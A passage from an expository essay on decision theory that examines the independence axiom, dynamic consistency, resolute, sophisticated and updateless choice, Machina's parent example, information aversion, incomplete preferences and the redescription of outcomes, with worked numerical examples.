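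George Ainslie's answer is that people make private rules for themselves, which work only as long as they never break them. A person who gives in once makes it harder to trust herself the next time, so each temptation puts the whole rule at stake. When the moment of choice comes, she therefore has a reason to keep B. But she has this reason only if she expects more choices of this kind, so it doesn't help in a tree that comes up once. Tying herself down wouldn't count as resolve either. When Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens and still sail away, the rope, rather than resolve, keeps him to his plan. An agent may also have to pay to bind herself in this way.

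### Why act on branches that didn't happen?

Suppose two people face the choice between A and B. They have the same wealth, the same tastes and the same information about the prizes. One reached the choice by winning a draw with a 25% chance of success, the other by winning a draw with a 90% chance. Under Machina's rule, the first takes B and the second takes A, although both face the same possible outcomes from here on. Hammond's axioms forbid this difference, which is the most counterintuitive part of the view.

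A defender can say that the two people are completing different plans. We accept that two people with the same options may have reason to act differently because one of them made a promise. But a promise usually matters because someone else is relying on it, and here the only one relying on it is an earlier self who has already borne her risk. Past consumption is a closer comparison, and Machina uses it in one of his examples. Someone who has just eaten pizza may reasonably choose a different dinner from someone who hasn't. Critics can reply that the pizza left her full, whereas the draw left no trace except her knowledge that it took place.

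Machina's best-known example is a mother who tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, then refuses to toss it again. Verbeek argues that preferences like hers either aren't forward-looking or let considerations that are irrelevant by her own values determine her choice. The common-ratio chooser has to accept that her preferences aren't forward-looking, because she cares about how the whole lottery distributes its outcomes, including those that can no longer happen.

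A commenter on the forum essay *On The Independence Axiom* objects that an agent who gives up separability passes over an option that would better satisfy her preferences in her present circumstances. Elliott Thornley, also commenting there, summarises a sharper version of this objection from Gustafsson's book. At the node, a resolute agent either acts against her preferences, which seems irrational, or has changed them to fit the plan, in which case she no longer has the preferences she set out to defend.

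The dilemma is a serious problem for a resolute agent who still prefers A at the node, but Machina's agent can reject both halves of it because her preferences were always over complete lotteries. She prefers A to B when there is no other risk and D to C when there is, and neither preference changes during the draw. The critic again assumes separability by taking her preference for A in the first case to be the one that applies after the draw. So the dilemma is decisive only for readers who think that a preference at a given time must be about what can still happen.

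*On The Independence Axiom* also discusses Benja Fallenstein's 2012 defence of independence. It rests on the principle that if one result of an experiment would make an action look more attractive than it does now, and the other result would make it look no less attractive, then it should already look more attractive. The essay's reply is that this assumes an ideal agent who surveys all possible histories from outside time. That reply is weak, since someone who picks the best complete plan takes much the same view. A better reply is that such a person satisfies the principle. If the draw succeeds, she will still rank B above A, as she did before it, and if it fails, the choice doesn't arise. The principle leads to independence only if she judges the action after each result as though the other result had never been possible.

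The same conflict arises when the agent doesn't know the probabilities. Hill (2020) gives a version of Ellsberg's example in which an investor's payoff, in millions of dollars, depends on which of three states (R, G or B) occurs.

| Investment | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| g₁ | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| f₂ | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| g₂ | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose she knows only the probability of R, and prefers investments whose chance of success she knows. She then chooses g₁ over f₁, because g₁ pays whenever R doesn't occur. She also chooses f₂ over g₂. If she learns that B hasn't occurred, the two pairs offer the same payoffs, so an agent who looks only forward must abandon one of her choices. Hill argues that economists have formulated dynamic consistency wrongly, and that a better formulation doesn't conflict with preferences like these.

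### What the agent has to remember

A plan-keeper has to know either her plan or the risks behind it, whereas an agent who looks only forward can forget how she got to a node. Etchart-Vincent adds that a plan-keeper can't simply solve a tree from its end backwards, and that comparing every plan separately may take an enormous amount of work. Machina's rule reduces the burden by giving her a method for evaluating what remains at each node. A written instruction would reduce it further, because she can follow "take B if the draw succeeds" without remembering why she wrote it.

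It is harder to say where her history begins. The choice between A and B always follows some earlier risk, since the person facing it might never have met the experimenter or might never have been born. If all these risks count, the table's first row describes a situation that never occurs, and if none do, her choices satisfy separability again. A rule that counts only the risks in the current decision problem needs a criterion for where one problem ends and the next begins, and people could draw that line in many places.

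Suppose the agent counts everything, and the choice between A and B is a small part of her whole lottery, the rest of which has a value of v. She then chooses almost like an expected-utility maximiser with the utilities given earlier for her indifference line at v, where $3,000 is worth 0.68 + 0.2v. She takes A over B and C over D if v is above 0.6, and B and D if it is below, so the common-ratio pattern disappears in both cases. Similar reasoning applies to any ranking whose value varies smoothly with the probabilities, because a small enough piece of a smooth curve is almost straight. The general claim is the title of a 1994 paper, *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences*.

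### Ranking policies once

The most thorough plan-keeper chooses a policy for her whole life before she observes anything, as in updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In a comment on *On The Independence Axiom*, Dai traces the theory partly to an argument, made two months earlier, that indexical uncertainty (uncertainty about where or when you are, rather than what the world is like) violates independence.

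An example shows why independence is less plausible there. A patient needs exactly one tablet, and none or two will leave her ill. She wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday with no memory of the other day, and can take a tablet each time. She might say there is a 50% chance that it is Monday, but she can't work out how good it would be to take a tablet on Monday without knowing what she does on Tuesday, because both days happen. Samuelson accepted independence because only one branch of a lottery ever occurs, and that reason doesn't apply here.

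The patient can still evaluate whole policies. Always taking a tablet gives her two, never taking one gives her none, and tossing a coin each time gives her a 50% chance of exactly one. So she should toss a coin, because that maximises expected utility over policies. The example therefore counts against treating Monday and Tuesday as branches of a lottery, but not against independence for lotteries over complete histories. According to Dai's comment, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the argument extends to more general kinds of uncertainty. Even so, the original write-up of updateless decision theory kept expected utility for uncertainty about mathematics, as a temporary placeholder.

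When an agent chooses her policy is a separate question from how she ranks policies. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails he asks her for $100, and on heads he pays her $250, but only if he predicted that she would pay on tails. Judged before the toss, the policy of paying gains $75 on average, so an updateless agent who maximises expected money hands over $100 after seeing tails. She pays because of what she would have received on heads, yet her ranking of policies satisfies independence. A more cautious updateless agent might value a policy by taking its worst result and adding the possible gain above that, multiplied by the square of the gain's probability. For her, paying is worth −100 + ¼ × 350, or −$12.50, so she refuses.

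Scott Garrabrant links the two questions more closely. In a 2022 comment that the essay quotes, Garrabrant calls expected utility maximisation a mistake because every argument for it assumes or implies that after an observation "you stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". This describes Hammond's argument well. But an agent who keeps caring about those worlds need not reject expected utility, as the example of the agent who maximises expected money shows.

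Garrabrant's positive proposal, geometric rationality, violates independence. Suppose Alice and Bob are choosing between two cities, one worth 9 to Alice and 1 to Bob, the other worth 1 to Alice and 9 to Bob. We first work out each person's expected value, then take the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. Either city scores √9 = 3. A coin toss between the cities gives each person an expected value of 5, so it scores 5. Alice and Bob therefore strictly prefer the toss to either city, which an expected-utility maximiser never would. The order of the steps matters. Taking a geometric mean over one person's possible outcomes would rank lotteries by the expected logarithm, which is still expected utility. Once the coin has landed, Alice and Bob hold a city that scores 3, and they would toss again if they started afresh. To stick with the first toss, they need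 to keep counting the result that didn't come up.

*On The Independence Axiom* combines these ideas into a general case against independence, which it compares to Euclid's parallel postulate. It mainly argues that independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation, and the trees above support this for agents who keep their plans. Its other arguments are weaker. For example, it explains the Allais choices partly by saying that people can accept more risk when the shared branch provides a large safety net. But as a commenter points out, people usually do the opposite, taking the safe million when the shared branch also pays $1 million and gambling when it pays nothing.

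The essay also appeals to ergodicity economics, in which an agent maximises the long-run growth of her wealth. Suppose each round of a repeated bet raises her wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%, with equal probability. Her expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but one win and one loss together multiply her wealth by 0.9, so over many rounds it almost certainly shrinks by about 5% a round. She therefore ranks such bets by the expected logarithm of wealth. If each round instead adds or subtracts fixed sums, she ranks bets by expected monetary gain. The essay concludes that her preferences depend on context and violate independence.

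Commenters point out, however, that the agent maximises an expected utility within either environment, so she satisfies independence there. They also note that she doesn't need to be resolute, because she would make the same choices if she started afresh after each round. The author replies that the agent's preferences cover the process as well as the final wealth, and switch when the process changes. That may distinguish her from someone with one fixed utility for final wealth, but it doesn't show that a sensible agent should carry out a plan she would otherwise abandon.

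### Does the demand for stability come back?

According to the theorem in *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, agents maximise expected utility if their choices depend only on the lotteries on offer and they would appoint successors that act as they do. The plan-keeper seems to meet the condition on successors. If she had to retire before the draw, she would appoint a candidate who takes B after it, as she would have done herself had she stayed. The theorem doesn't apply to her because her choices depend on more than the lotteries on offer. Choosing between A and B, she takes A if no risk came before and B if she reached the choice through a 25% draw.

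However, the candidate must treat her past risks as his own. Suppose she could appoint an exact duplicate of herself who starts work that day and counts only risks borne since then. After a successful draw, the duplicate would treat the choice between A and B as his first and take A. She would rather appoint someone who takes B, so she would reject the duplicate even though he ranks lotteries exactly as she does. She can avoid this by leaving instructions or by choosing a duplicate who adopts her past risks. Someone continuing her own life already has this link to her past, but a new leader doesn't.

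The same problem affects her own first choice. Suppose she starts planning when someone offers her A or B, and she takes A. A moment earlier, she may have thought she had only a 25% chance of getting the offer and would otherwise get nothing. If she had chosen her policy then, she would have planned to take B. Ranking policies once therefore settles every choice after the starting point, but not whether she would have endorsed that starting point a moment earlier.

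Updateless agents respond by choosing their policy from the earliest possible starting point. This makes the policy stable, since there is no earlier point from which to revise it. But most ordinary choices are then improbable branches of a large lottery, and as we saw, an agent with a smooth ranking treats each one almost as an expected-utility maximiser would. The common-ratio chooser no longer picks both A and D. If the rest of the lottery treats Alice and Bob equally, there is also almost no reason to toss a coin over one improbable dispute between them. Departures from expected utility remain where a policy affects a large share of the probability, for example when one rule governs thousands of similar choices. They also remain for rankings that aren't smooth, such as Wald's worst-payoff rule, under which even a very improbable branch can determine the choice.

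## The view that an agent should predict its later choices

An agent who can't rely on keeping a plan can still predict what she will do instead. In sophisticated choice, she uses backward induction to predict her move at each later node and rules out every plan she would abandon. Of the plans that remain, she picks the one whose lottery she ranks highest.

We can solve the common-ratio tree this way for the earlier agent with weighted utilities. She predicts that if the one-in-four draw succeeds, she will take A, the sure $3,000, so she can't plan on taking B, the 80% chance of $4,000. She prefers D, a 20% chance of $4,000 overall, but must expect C, a 25% chance of $3,000, which she values at only 0.179.

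Now suppose a friend offers to make the later choice for her and take B, in return for part of her chance of winning. When a lottery offers only $4,000 or nothing, she values it at the probability of winning, so she will accept any arrangement that leaves her more than a 17.9% chance of $4,000. For example, she would let the friend cancel one win in ten, which leaves her with 18%.

Foresight does protect her from a simpler trap. Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, considers someone with the Allais preferences who has an 11% chance of reaching Raiffa's choice between $1 million and a gamble on $5 million. Before the draw, she can commit herself to the sure million and receive a $10 bonus whatever happens. She would rather plan to gamble, so if she ignores her later preferences, she turns the bonus down. But if the draw succeeds, she takes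 the million anyway. Whether or not it succeeds, she ends up $10 worse off than if she had accepted the offer. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes the bonus.

The economists Edi Karni and Zvi Safra defended agents who choose in this way. On their view, it isn't irrational for an agent's ranking to change during a decision problem if she foresees the change and allows for it. It would be a mistake to start a plan she was going to abandon. One of their examples is the English auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder is left. *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker 1988) reports their finding that, in this auction, independence is equivalent to never preferring in advance a bidding plan that one knows one won't follow. As the price rises, a bidder's chances change, much as they do after a successful draw, so if she violates independence, she may want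 a different limit from the one she set at the start. Karni and Safra accept this if she takes it into account when she first bids.

### Paying for a plan that was free

The friend's offer leaves her with an 18% chance of $4,000, although she would have had a 20% chance if she had taken B herself. She also pays to have fewer options later. In Gustafsson's money pump, she pays $10 for something she could have kept for free.

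Rabinowicz replies on the agent's behalf that her choice can't be criticised on the ground that another plan would have done better, if she couldn't have carried out that plan. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, Gustafsson follows Steele (2010) in rejecting a similar defence of cyclic preferences. The criticism concerns the agent's preferences, not her first move, and those preferences are the only reason she can't carry out the better plan.

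This answer shows that something about the agent costs her money, but not that her ranking of lotteries is at fault. Machina's agent ranks the four lotteries the same way and pays nothing, because she still counts the risks she has borne. The sophisticated agent pays because she combines that ranking with separability.

Another tree makes her regret her choice as soon as she learns the result of the draw. At the start she can move up or down:

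- If she moves up, she faces the usual draw for a choice between A and B.
- If she moves down, she pays $10 and faces the same draw, but a successful draw leads to a choice between B and nothing.

Moving up would give her C, because she would take A. Moving down gives her D minus $10, which she prefers to C. But whether or not the draw then succeeds, she wishes she had moved up. If it fails, she has lost $10 that she would have kept. If it succeeds, the best she can get is B minus $10, when she could have been choosing between A and B.

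Rabinowicz, citing McClennen, notes that this regret needn't last. If she takes B and wins, she has $3,990, but if she had moved up, she would have taken A and received $3,000. This makes her regret less damaging to the approach, though she could have predicted it with certainty.

In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too* (1995), Rabinowicz also proposes a compromise called wise choice, in which an agent combines foresight with some ability to adjust her preferences to a plan she has chosen. She can plan to take B if she expects to be able to resist A after the draw, and otherwise take her expected weakness into account. This seems closer to how people manage their own weaknesses than pure foresight or pure resolve. However, when she keeps to a plan, her reasons for doing so raise the same questions as those of McClennen's resolute agent.

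### Refusing free information

Wakker argues that anyone who violates independence will sometimes refuse free information, and will consider the refusal fully rational. Suppose the draw has already taken place and the result is in a sealed envelope. The agent must hand in her choice between A and B today, and it will count only if the draw succeeded. She may open the envelope before choosing.

| | Envelope sealed | Envelope opened |
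|---|---|---|
| Her choice | B | A, if the draw succeeded |
| Chance of nothing | 80% | 75% |
| Chance of $3,000 | 0% | 25% |
| Chance of $4,000 | 20% | 0% |
| Value to her now | 0.200 | 0.179 |

She would give up one win in ten to leave the envelope sealed. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose A in both cases, and so wouldn't mind opening it.

Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on “Nonexpected utility as aversion of information”*, points out that the refusal depends on a single draw deciding whether either choice counts. If A and B instead had separate draws, each with a one-in-four chance of success, an agent who knew both results could choose a lottery whose draw had succeeded. She would get A 25% of the time and B another 18.75% of the time. She values this at about 0.34, so she would be glad to look.

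People may also avoid information because they fear bad news or dislike the effort of thinking about it. Wakker sets these reasons aside by assuming that the information changes only the agent's beliefs about the draw. In the same commentaries, David Kelsey objects that someone might reasonably decline a test for a gene that causes death around age 40, even if the result would affect none of her decisions. Wakker replies that she should be indifferent to the test if the result affected neither her actions nor her utilities, but suspects that in Kelsey's example the knowledge does change her utilities.

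This is a fair answer, but Wakker acknowledges that it lets defenders of independence explain away any refusal of free information by saying that the information changed something else. The principle that free information is never unwelcome may then be more a proposal about how to describe decision problems than a separate reason for independence.

Wakker also concedes that the result is partly trivial, because an agent who chooses beforehand will favour what she prefers beforehand. She ranks D above C, and opening the envelope would lead her to choose C, so refusing to open it is another way of binding herself and doesn't reveal a further fault. The refusal also depends on separability, since Machina's agent could open the envelope, find that the draw had succeeded, and still hand in B.

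An agent may dislike partial information even when she has no later choice to make. *Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) studies people who would rather learn the result of a lottery all at once than in stages. They evaluate a staged lottery by folding it back, so the stages themselves matter to them.

Kelsey also asked whether an agent who never refuses free information must have a complete and transitive ordering, as Hammond's axioms require. Wakker thought she probably need not. Such an agent could always prefer a tree that differs from another only by giving her more information, and make any choice between trees that don't differ in this way.

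### Giving up completeness instead

The philosopher Isaac Levi kept the independence axiom and gave up the ordering axiom. Levi's agent may be undecided between several utility functions, several probability distributions, or both. *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, describes this kind of rule as one where an option is admissible if it maximises expected utility for at least one probability-utility pair in a fixed set of such pairs.

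Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0 and winning $4,000 has a utility of 1, but the agent hasn't settled on a utility for $3,000 and allows anything from 0.75 to 0.85. Both A and B are admissible, because A is better if the utility of $3,000 is above 0.8 and B is better if it is below. The same is true of C and D. She may therefore choose A from one pair and D from the other, like the common-ratio chooser. But she doesn't prefer A to B or D to C, so she doesn't violate independence. Mixing every option with the same third lottery leaves the admissible choices unchanged, since it doesn't affect which option is best under any of her utility functions.

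Her choices don't come from a ranking of pairs. Suppose three actions have these utilities:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 |
| y | 0 | 1 |
| z | 0.55 | 0.55 |

One agent thinks the probability of state 1 is either 20% or 80%, while another allows every probability from 20% to 80%. When choosing between any two actions, they accept the same ones. But when x, y and z are all available, the first agent rejects z, because under each of her probabilities either x or y has an expected utility of 0.8. The second agent accepts z, because at a probability of 50% x and y each have an expected utility of only 0.5. In general, Seidenfeld and colleagues find that the rule distinguishes any two different sets of probabilities, although choices between pairs of actions can't always distinguish them.

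In the common-ratio tree, an agent who follows Levi's rule can plan to take B, and B is still admissible after a successful draw. If she keeps to her plan whenever it remains admissible, she has no reason to accept the friend's offer to bind her. Taking B herself gives her a 20% chance of $4,000, which is better under every utility function in her set than the 18% chance she would get by accepting.

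### Seidenfeld's argument and the replies

Seidenfeld (1988), in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*, considers two ways of departing from expected utility: giving up independence and giving up ordering. According to an *Editors' Note* in the journal, he argues for giving up ordering, because giving up independence leads to a kind of incoherence in sequential decisions that Levi's theory avoids. McClennen would rather give up independence, and Hammond opposes giving up either.

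The argument relies on dynamic substitution, the principle that an acceptable plan should remain acceptable when we replace one of its moves with an equally good one. A sophisticated agent can violate this principle in the tree where she moves up or down. She moves down, paying $10 for a one-in-four chance of a choice between B and nothing. Suppose she considers $2,700 for sure exactly as good as B. If we replace B with $2,700 on the lower branch, moving down gives her a 25% chance of $2,700, minus $10. This is clearly worse than C, so she now moves up.

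The economist Irving LaValle points out in the commentaries on Wakker that analysts often simplify a large decision tree by replacing a distant part of it with a sum of equal value. If independence fails, this replacement can change which first move looks best.

McClennen objected that dynamic substitution begs the question. Someone who violates independence denies that swapping equally good lotteries at a chance node leaves the value of the whole unchanged, so she has no obvious reason to accept the same principle at decision nodes.

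Seidenfeld answered with a proof that a sophisticated agent has to accept it. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are stable, that she chooses plans by a single ordering, and that a plan is available to her if backward induction permits its later moves.

1. Take two plans that differ only at one decision node, where one chooses B and the other an equally good $2,700. At the start, let the agent either move towards this node or take some clearly worse option.
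2. At the later node, she would be willing to take B or $2,700, so both plans are acceptable at the start.
3. Two acceptable plans must tie in her ordering. Replacing one with the other therefore can't affect what is acceptable in any other problem.

Rabinowicz rejects the second step because that step depends on what the agent expects to do when her later options tie. She may expect to follow whatever plan she has adopted, since she has no reason to depart from it. Both plans are then open to her, but she prefers the one that takes B, because it gives her D while the other gives her only a 25% chance of $2,700. If she instead thinks she is equally likely to take either option, she can't count on carrying out either plan, so neither is open to her.

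A third approach makes the second step valid. The agent counts a plan as open if she might carry it out, and values it by what she expects to happen once she starts. The two plans then have the same value, but that value depends on what else will be available. Suppose the agent with weighted utilities gives both $2,700 and $3,000 a weight of 0.8.

| Available after a successful draw | What she expects overall | Value |
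|---|---|---|
| B and $2,700 | 10% chance of $4,000, 12.5% chance of $2,700 | 0.185 |
| Only B | 20% chance of $4,000 | 0.200 |
| Only $2,700 | 25% chance of $2,700 | 0.168 |

If her alternative at the start is an 18% chance of $4,000, the plan to take $2,700 is acceptable only when B is also available. The plan to take B is acceptable whether or not the $2,700 is available. No fixed ordering of plans gives this result, so the third step of the proof fails.

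Rabinowicz recounts that Seidenfeld continued the exchange in 2000, arguing that someone who violates independence can still find two plans admissible in the same sequential decision while strictly preferring one of them. Rabinowicz's first approach seems the best answer, because such an agent loses nothing by following the preferred plan when the later options tie. But her past plans then affect what she does, if only to break ties, which a purely forward-looking agent wouldn't allow.

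Levi's rule satisfies dynamic substitution without any assumption about ties. Two options are equally good under this rule only if they have the same expected utility under every pair in the agent's set. Replacing one with the other leaves the expected utility of every plan unchanged under every pair, so the same plans remain admissible.

But the rule doesn't specify which admissible option to take. Levi allowed the agent to decide by considering security, which can lead to familiar problems. If she always takes the admissible option with the best worst outcome, she will choose A over B after a successful draw. Foreseeing this, she may accept a friend's offer that gives her B but cancels one win in twenty. That leaves her a 19% chance of $4,000, which is better than C if $3,000 has a utility below 0.76. She may therefore accept a lower chance of winning than she could have had by choosing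 B herself, although nothing forces her to.

The person torn between teaching and nursing has a similar problem, since she may turn down the better-paid teaching job and later accept the original one. She can avoid this by acting on the same utility function throughout, but then her earlier choices limit her later ones. Gustafsson argues that rationality also requires completeness, using a money pump that doesn't assume the other axioms.

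A cautious agent of this kind may also refuse free information. Suppose she can bet on a fair coin that has already landed, winning $110 on heads and losing $100 on tails, and for sums this small she cares only about the average payoff. The bet is worth $5 on average, so she has to accept it. She has no idea whether a certain horse has won a race, and allows every probability from 0 to 1 that it did. Someone offers to tell her whether the two results match, meaning heads and a win, or tails and a loss.

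If they match, the coin landed heads exactly when the horse won, so heads could now have any probability. If they don't match, it landed heads exactly when the horse lost, and she is just as unsure. Declining the bet is therefore admissible whichever answer she hears, and she declines because she is cautious. Before she hears the answer, taking the bet has higher expected utility under every probability distribution in her set, so she would rather not be told.

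## Whether outcomes and probabilities describe everything that matters

So far we have described nearly every agent's options as lists of outcomes with probabilities. This description leaves out how an outcome came about. It also merges all the agent's uncertainty, including uncertainty about which scenario is coming, into one set of probabilities. Most of the arguments for expected utility depend on both simplifications, and an agent can avoid many of these arguments by rejecting either one.

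### A parent with one treat

In Machina's example of the parent and the coin, a mother has a single treat that she can't divide between her daughter and her son. She is indifferent between giving it to either child, but she would rather toss a fair coin, and she prefers a fair coin to a biased one. Independence rules out this combination of preferences. If giving the treat to the daughter is exactly as good as giving it to the son, the two options must remain equally good when each is mixed evenly with giving it to the son. The first mixture is the fair coin toss and the second is giving the treat to the son for sure, so the toss can't be better.

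Suppose a mother tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat, and her daughter wins. Her son points out that she prefers tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat, and he asks her to toss again. She refuses, and Machina defends her by arguing that past risks can still matter. But we could also say that the list of outcomes was incomplete from the start, because it included who got the treat but not whether the children were treated fairly.

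### Fairness and regret as part of the outcome

Suppose the mother assigns a utility of 1 to either child getting the treat through a fair toss, 0.8 to either child getting it because she picked that child, and 0 to nobody getting it. She then maximises expected utility by tossing the coin. Once it has landed, she has an outcome with a utility of 1, so a second toss can't improve on it, and she no longer needs to consider the risk that has passed. These utilities also imply that she should toss the coin even if doing so carries a 15% chance that she drops the treat and spoils it, because tossing would still have an expected utility of 0.85, compared with 0.8 for picking a child.

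The common-ratio chooser can explain her choices in a similar way. She picks A, a sure $3,000, over B, an 80% chance of $4,000, but picks D, a 20% chance of $4,000, over C, a 25% chance of $3,000. Perhaps winning nothing is worse for her when she regrets having just turned down a sure $3,000. If $4,000 has a utility of 1, $3,000 has 0.75, nothing has 0, and nothing with regret has −0.5, then A has an expected utility of 0.75 and B only 0.7, while C has 0.1875 and D has 0.2, so both of her choices maximise expected utility.

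Regret also changes what we can conclude from the money pump. If she reaches the choice between A and B through a one-in-four draw, taking B exposes her to regret, so she will take A. She may still pay the trader $10 beforehand to settle on B, but she isn't paying for nothing, because the $10 spares her from turning down a sure $3,000. Waiting and then taking B for free wouldn't be better in every case, since it would leave her with a 5% chance of regret.

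### Why unlimited redescription is a problem

If we may always add to the description of an outcome, independence excludes no ranking of lotteries. Given any ranking, let V(p) be a number that is higher for lotteries that rank higher. We can replace each outcome x of a lottery p with "x, obtained from p" and give every such outcome a utility of V(p), so that the expected utility of p is also V(p). For example, the rule that picks the action with expected value closest to 12 maximises expected utility if each redescribed outcome's utility is minus the distance between its lottery's expected value and 12.

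The parent example is closer to this trick than it first appears. Because the mother prefers a fair coin to a slightly biased one, the description of each outcome has to include the coin's exact bias as well as who won the toss. Each bias therefore has its own pair of outcomes, and expected utility theory places no restriction on how she ranks coins by their bias. It restricts only how she trades fairness against other things, such as the risk of dropping the treat.

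Transitivity faces the same threat. Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) discusses a man named Maurice who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying home. Mountaineering frightens him and sightseeing bores him, but he thinks it would be cowardly to stay home when he could be in the mountains. If we distinguish staying home after turning down Rome from staying home after turning down the mountains, the cycle disappears. He ranks the first kind of staying home highest, then Rome, then mountaineering, and the second kind last. We can remove any cycle this way if we include in the description of each option what the agent turned down to get it.

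Broome's solution is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The mother passes this test easily, since fairness is a good reason for a preference. Maurice passes if avoiding cowardice is a good reason for him, but not if he is only looking for an excuse.

Regret is unpleasant, which is a reason to prefer an outcome without it, but only if the chooser would actually feel it. If the common-ratio chooser would take B after swallowing a pill that prevented any regret, then regret explains her original choice. If she would still take A, she must value the certainty itself, and it is harder to say why $3,000 would be worth more to her, once she has it, because it had been certain.

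Broome uses this problem against the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. He argues that transitivity rules out nothing unless rationality also requires indifference between some outcomes. In *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory*, Mamou replies that standard decision theory already assumes a description that captures everything relevant to the agent. On this view, the axioms apply only after the description is settled.

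Mamou's reply stops the axioms from becoming empty. If Maurice's description can't change from one choice to the next, he can violate transitivity. But an observer can't tell from his choices alone whether he has, because that depends on which differences matter to him, and he never faces a choice between his two ways of staying home. So the claim that consistency alone leads to expected utility is too strong. We also have to know what the agent cares about or, if Broome is right, what it is reasonable to care about.

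### Outcomes that could follow any action

A similar dispute arose over *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, whose first axiom is that choice depends only on the lotteries on offer. A commenter objected that this is either trivially true or clearly false. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an outcome can include the action itself, as in "I climb the mountain and it is sunny", so the value of an action depends on its outcomes by definition. But if outcomes include only what the action causes, the axiom is false, because people sometimes climb mountains for the sake of climbing.

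The essay's author replied that the theorem requires every scenario to be possible, so an agent can't describe outcomes however she likes. If climbing is an action and "I don't climb, and it is sunny" is an outcome, there must be a scenario in which climbing is certain to result in not climbing. Since that makes no sense, we have to treat climbing as an outcome. The actions are then more basic, such as signals to the muscles, and most sequences of these signals would leave a person in front of a mountain still on the ground. The commenter answered that a dancer, or someone who has just got off a long flight, may enjoy moving for its own sake. The author had already conceded that the theorem fails for anyone who cares directly about her actions, however we define them.

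The reply shows that the condition isn't trivial, but it also creates a problem for the mother. If outcomes include fairness, one of them is that the daughter gets the treat by winning a fair toss against the son. The theorem about successors requires a scenario in which this outcome is certain, and another in which it has a 75% chance and the son's winning a fair toss has a 25% chance. A toss with those odds isn't fair, so neither scenario can exist. Hammond's theorem has the same problem because it allows any outcome at the end of any branch, as does von Neumann and Morgenstern's because it requires a ranking of every possible lottery. Describing outcomes more fully makes the axioms easier to satisfy, but it rules out some of the scenarios that the proofs need.

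Those theorems therefore hold for agents who care about results that could come about in any way, such as money or survival. Arguments that rely on a few decision trees are easier to defend. The money pump still works against a common-ratio chooser who feels no regret, because for her the outcomes in that tree are only sums of money.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem also applies in part, because its utilities can include any insult or regret. But it assumes that these utilities don't change with the agent's beliefs, and the mother's do. If the coin is certain to land heads, or certain to land tails, tossing it is no better than giving the treat to her daughter. By the combination condition, tossing a fair coin should then be no better either. But she prefers the fair toss, which violates the condition.

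### What follows when outcomes are limited

Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, asks what outcome-based choice implies when the structure of a game limits which outcomes can follow each action. Suppose you are arguing with your friend Barbara. You can stay, leave calmly, or leave and slam the door. If you stay, she may start shouting. You might want to slam the door only if you believe she would have shouted. Whichever way you leave, the actions that take place are the same whether or not she would have shouted, so your choice between the two ways of leaving depends on something that never happens. If we include what Barbara would have done in the outcome, your preferences again depend only on outcomes.

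Utilities can seem to depend on her reaction when preferences don't. Perea gives these utilities as an example:

| | She would shout | She wouldn't shout |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0 |
| Slam the door | 3 | 2 |
| Leave calmly | 5 | 4 |

Adding 1 to every value in the second column doesn't change any ranking, and it makes slamming the door worth 3 and leaving calmly worth 5 in both cases. The outcomes therefore don't need to mention what she would have done. But if we raise the value of slamming the door from 3 to 6 in the case where she would shout, you slam the door when you expect her to shout and leave calmly when you don't. Adding a constant to a column can't remove this difference, so the outcomes must include her reaction.

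Perea then compares two conditions. The first is that your ranking of two strategies depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes each would bring about. The second is that you maximise the expected value of a utility function defined on outcomes. The second implies the first, but not the other way round. In a three-player game, a player has three strategies, and the other two players' moves create four possible states. The table shows the outcomes, with the player's utility in brackets.

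| Strategy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | z₁ (−1) | z₃ (0) | z₁ (1) | z₄ (0) |
| Second | z₅ (0) | z₂ (0) | z₆ (0) | z₂ (0) |
| Third | z₇ (0) | z₇ (0) | z₈ (0) | z₈ (0) |

The outcome z₁ has a utility of −1 in state 1 and 1 in state 3. Adding a constant to each column can't make these equal, because the repeated outcomes z₇, z₂ and z₈ force all four constants to be the same. The player seems to be indifferent between z₇ and z₂ and between z₂ and z₈, yet seems to prefer z₇ to z₁ and z₁ to z₈.

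Still, the player satisfies the weaker condition, which applies only when two different beliefs give the same outcome probabilities for a pair of strategies. That never happens here, because the outcome probabilities for any two of the strategies determine the probability of every state. The condition therefore never links the player's choice under one belief to a choice under another.

Perea proves that the two conditions are equivalent if the player has only two strategies, if everyone observes all past moves, or if there are only two players and they never forget what they did or knew. The proof assumes that the player assigns utilities to combinations of strategies and states and maximises their expected value, and that no strategy is always at least as good as another and sometimes better. Outside these cases, depending only on outcomes can be a very weak requirement. It is powerful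 in the lottery theorems because they let the same outcome appear in any scenario, with any probability.

### Lotteries in two stages

Even if the outcomes are described completely, an agent may care about how chance leads to them. *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom* (Segal, 1990) studies lotteries whose prizes are tickets for other lotteries. Segal's alternative to reduction is compound independence, under which replacing one of these tickets with one the agent prefers improves the two-stage lottery.

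Segal shows that reduction, compound independence and continuity together imply expected utility. Under compound independence, if p is at least as good as q, then replacing q with p in any two-stage lottery gives a lottery that is at least as good. Reduction makes each two-stage lottery equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities. So αp + (1−α)r is at least as good as αq + (1−α)r for any lottery r and probability α, which is the independence axiom.

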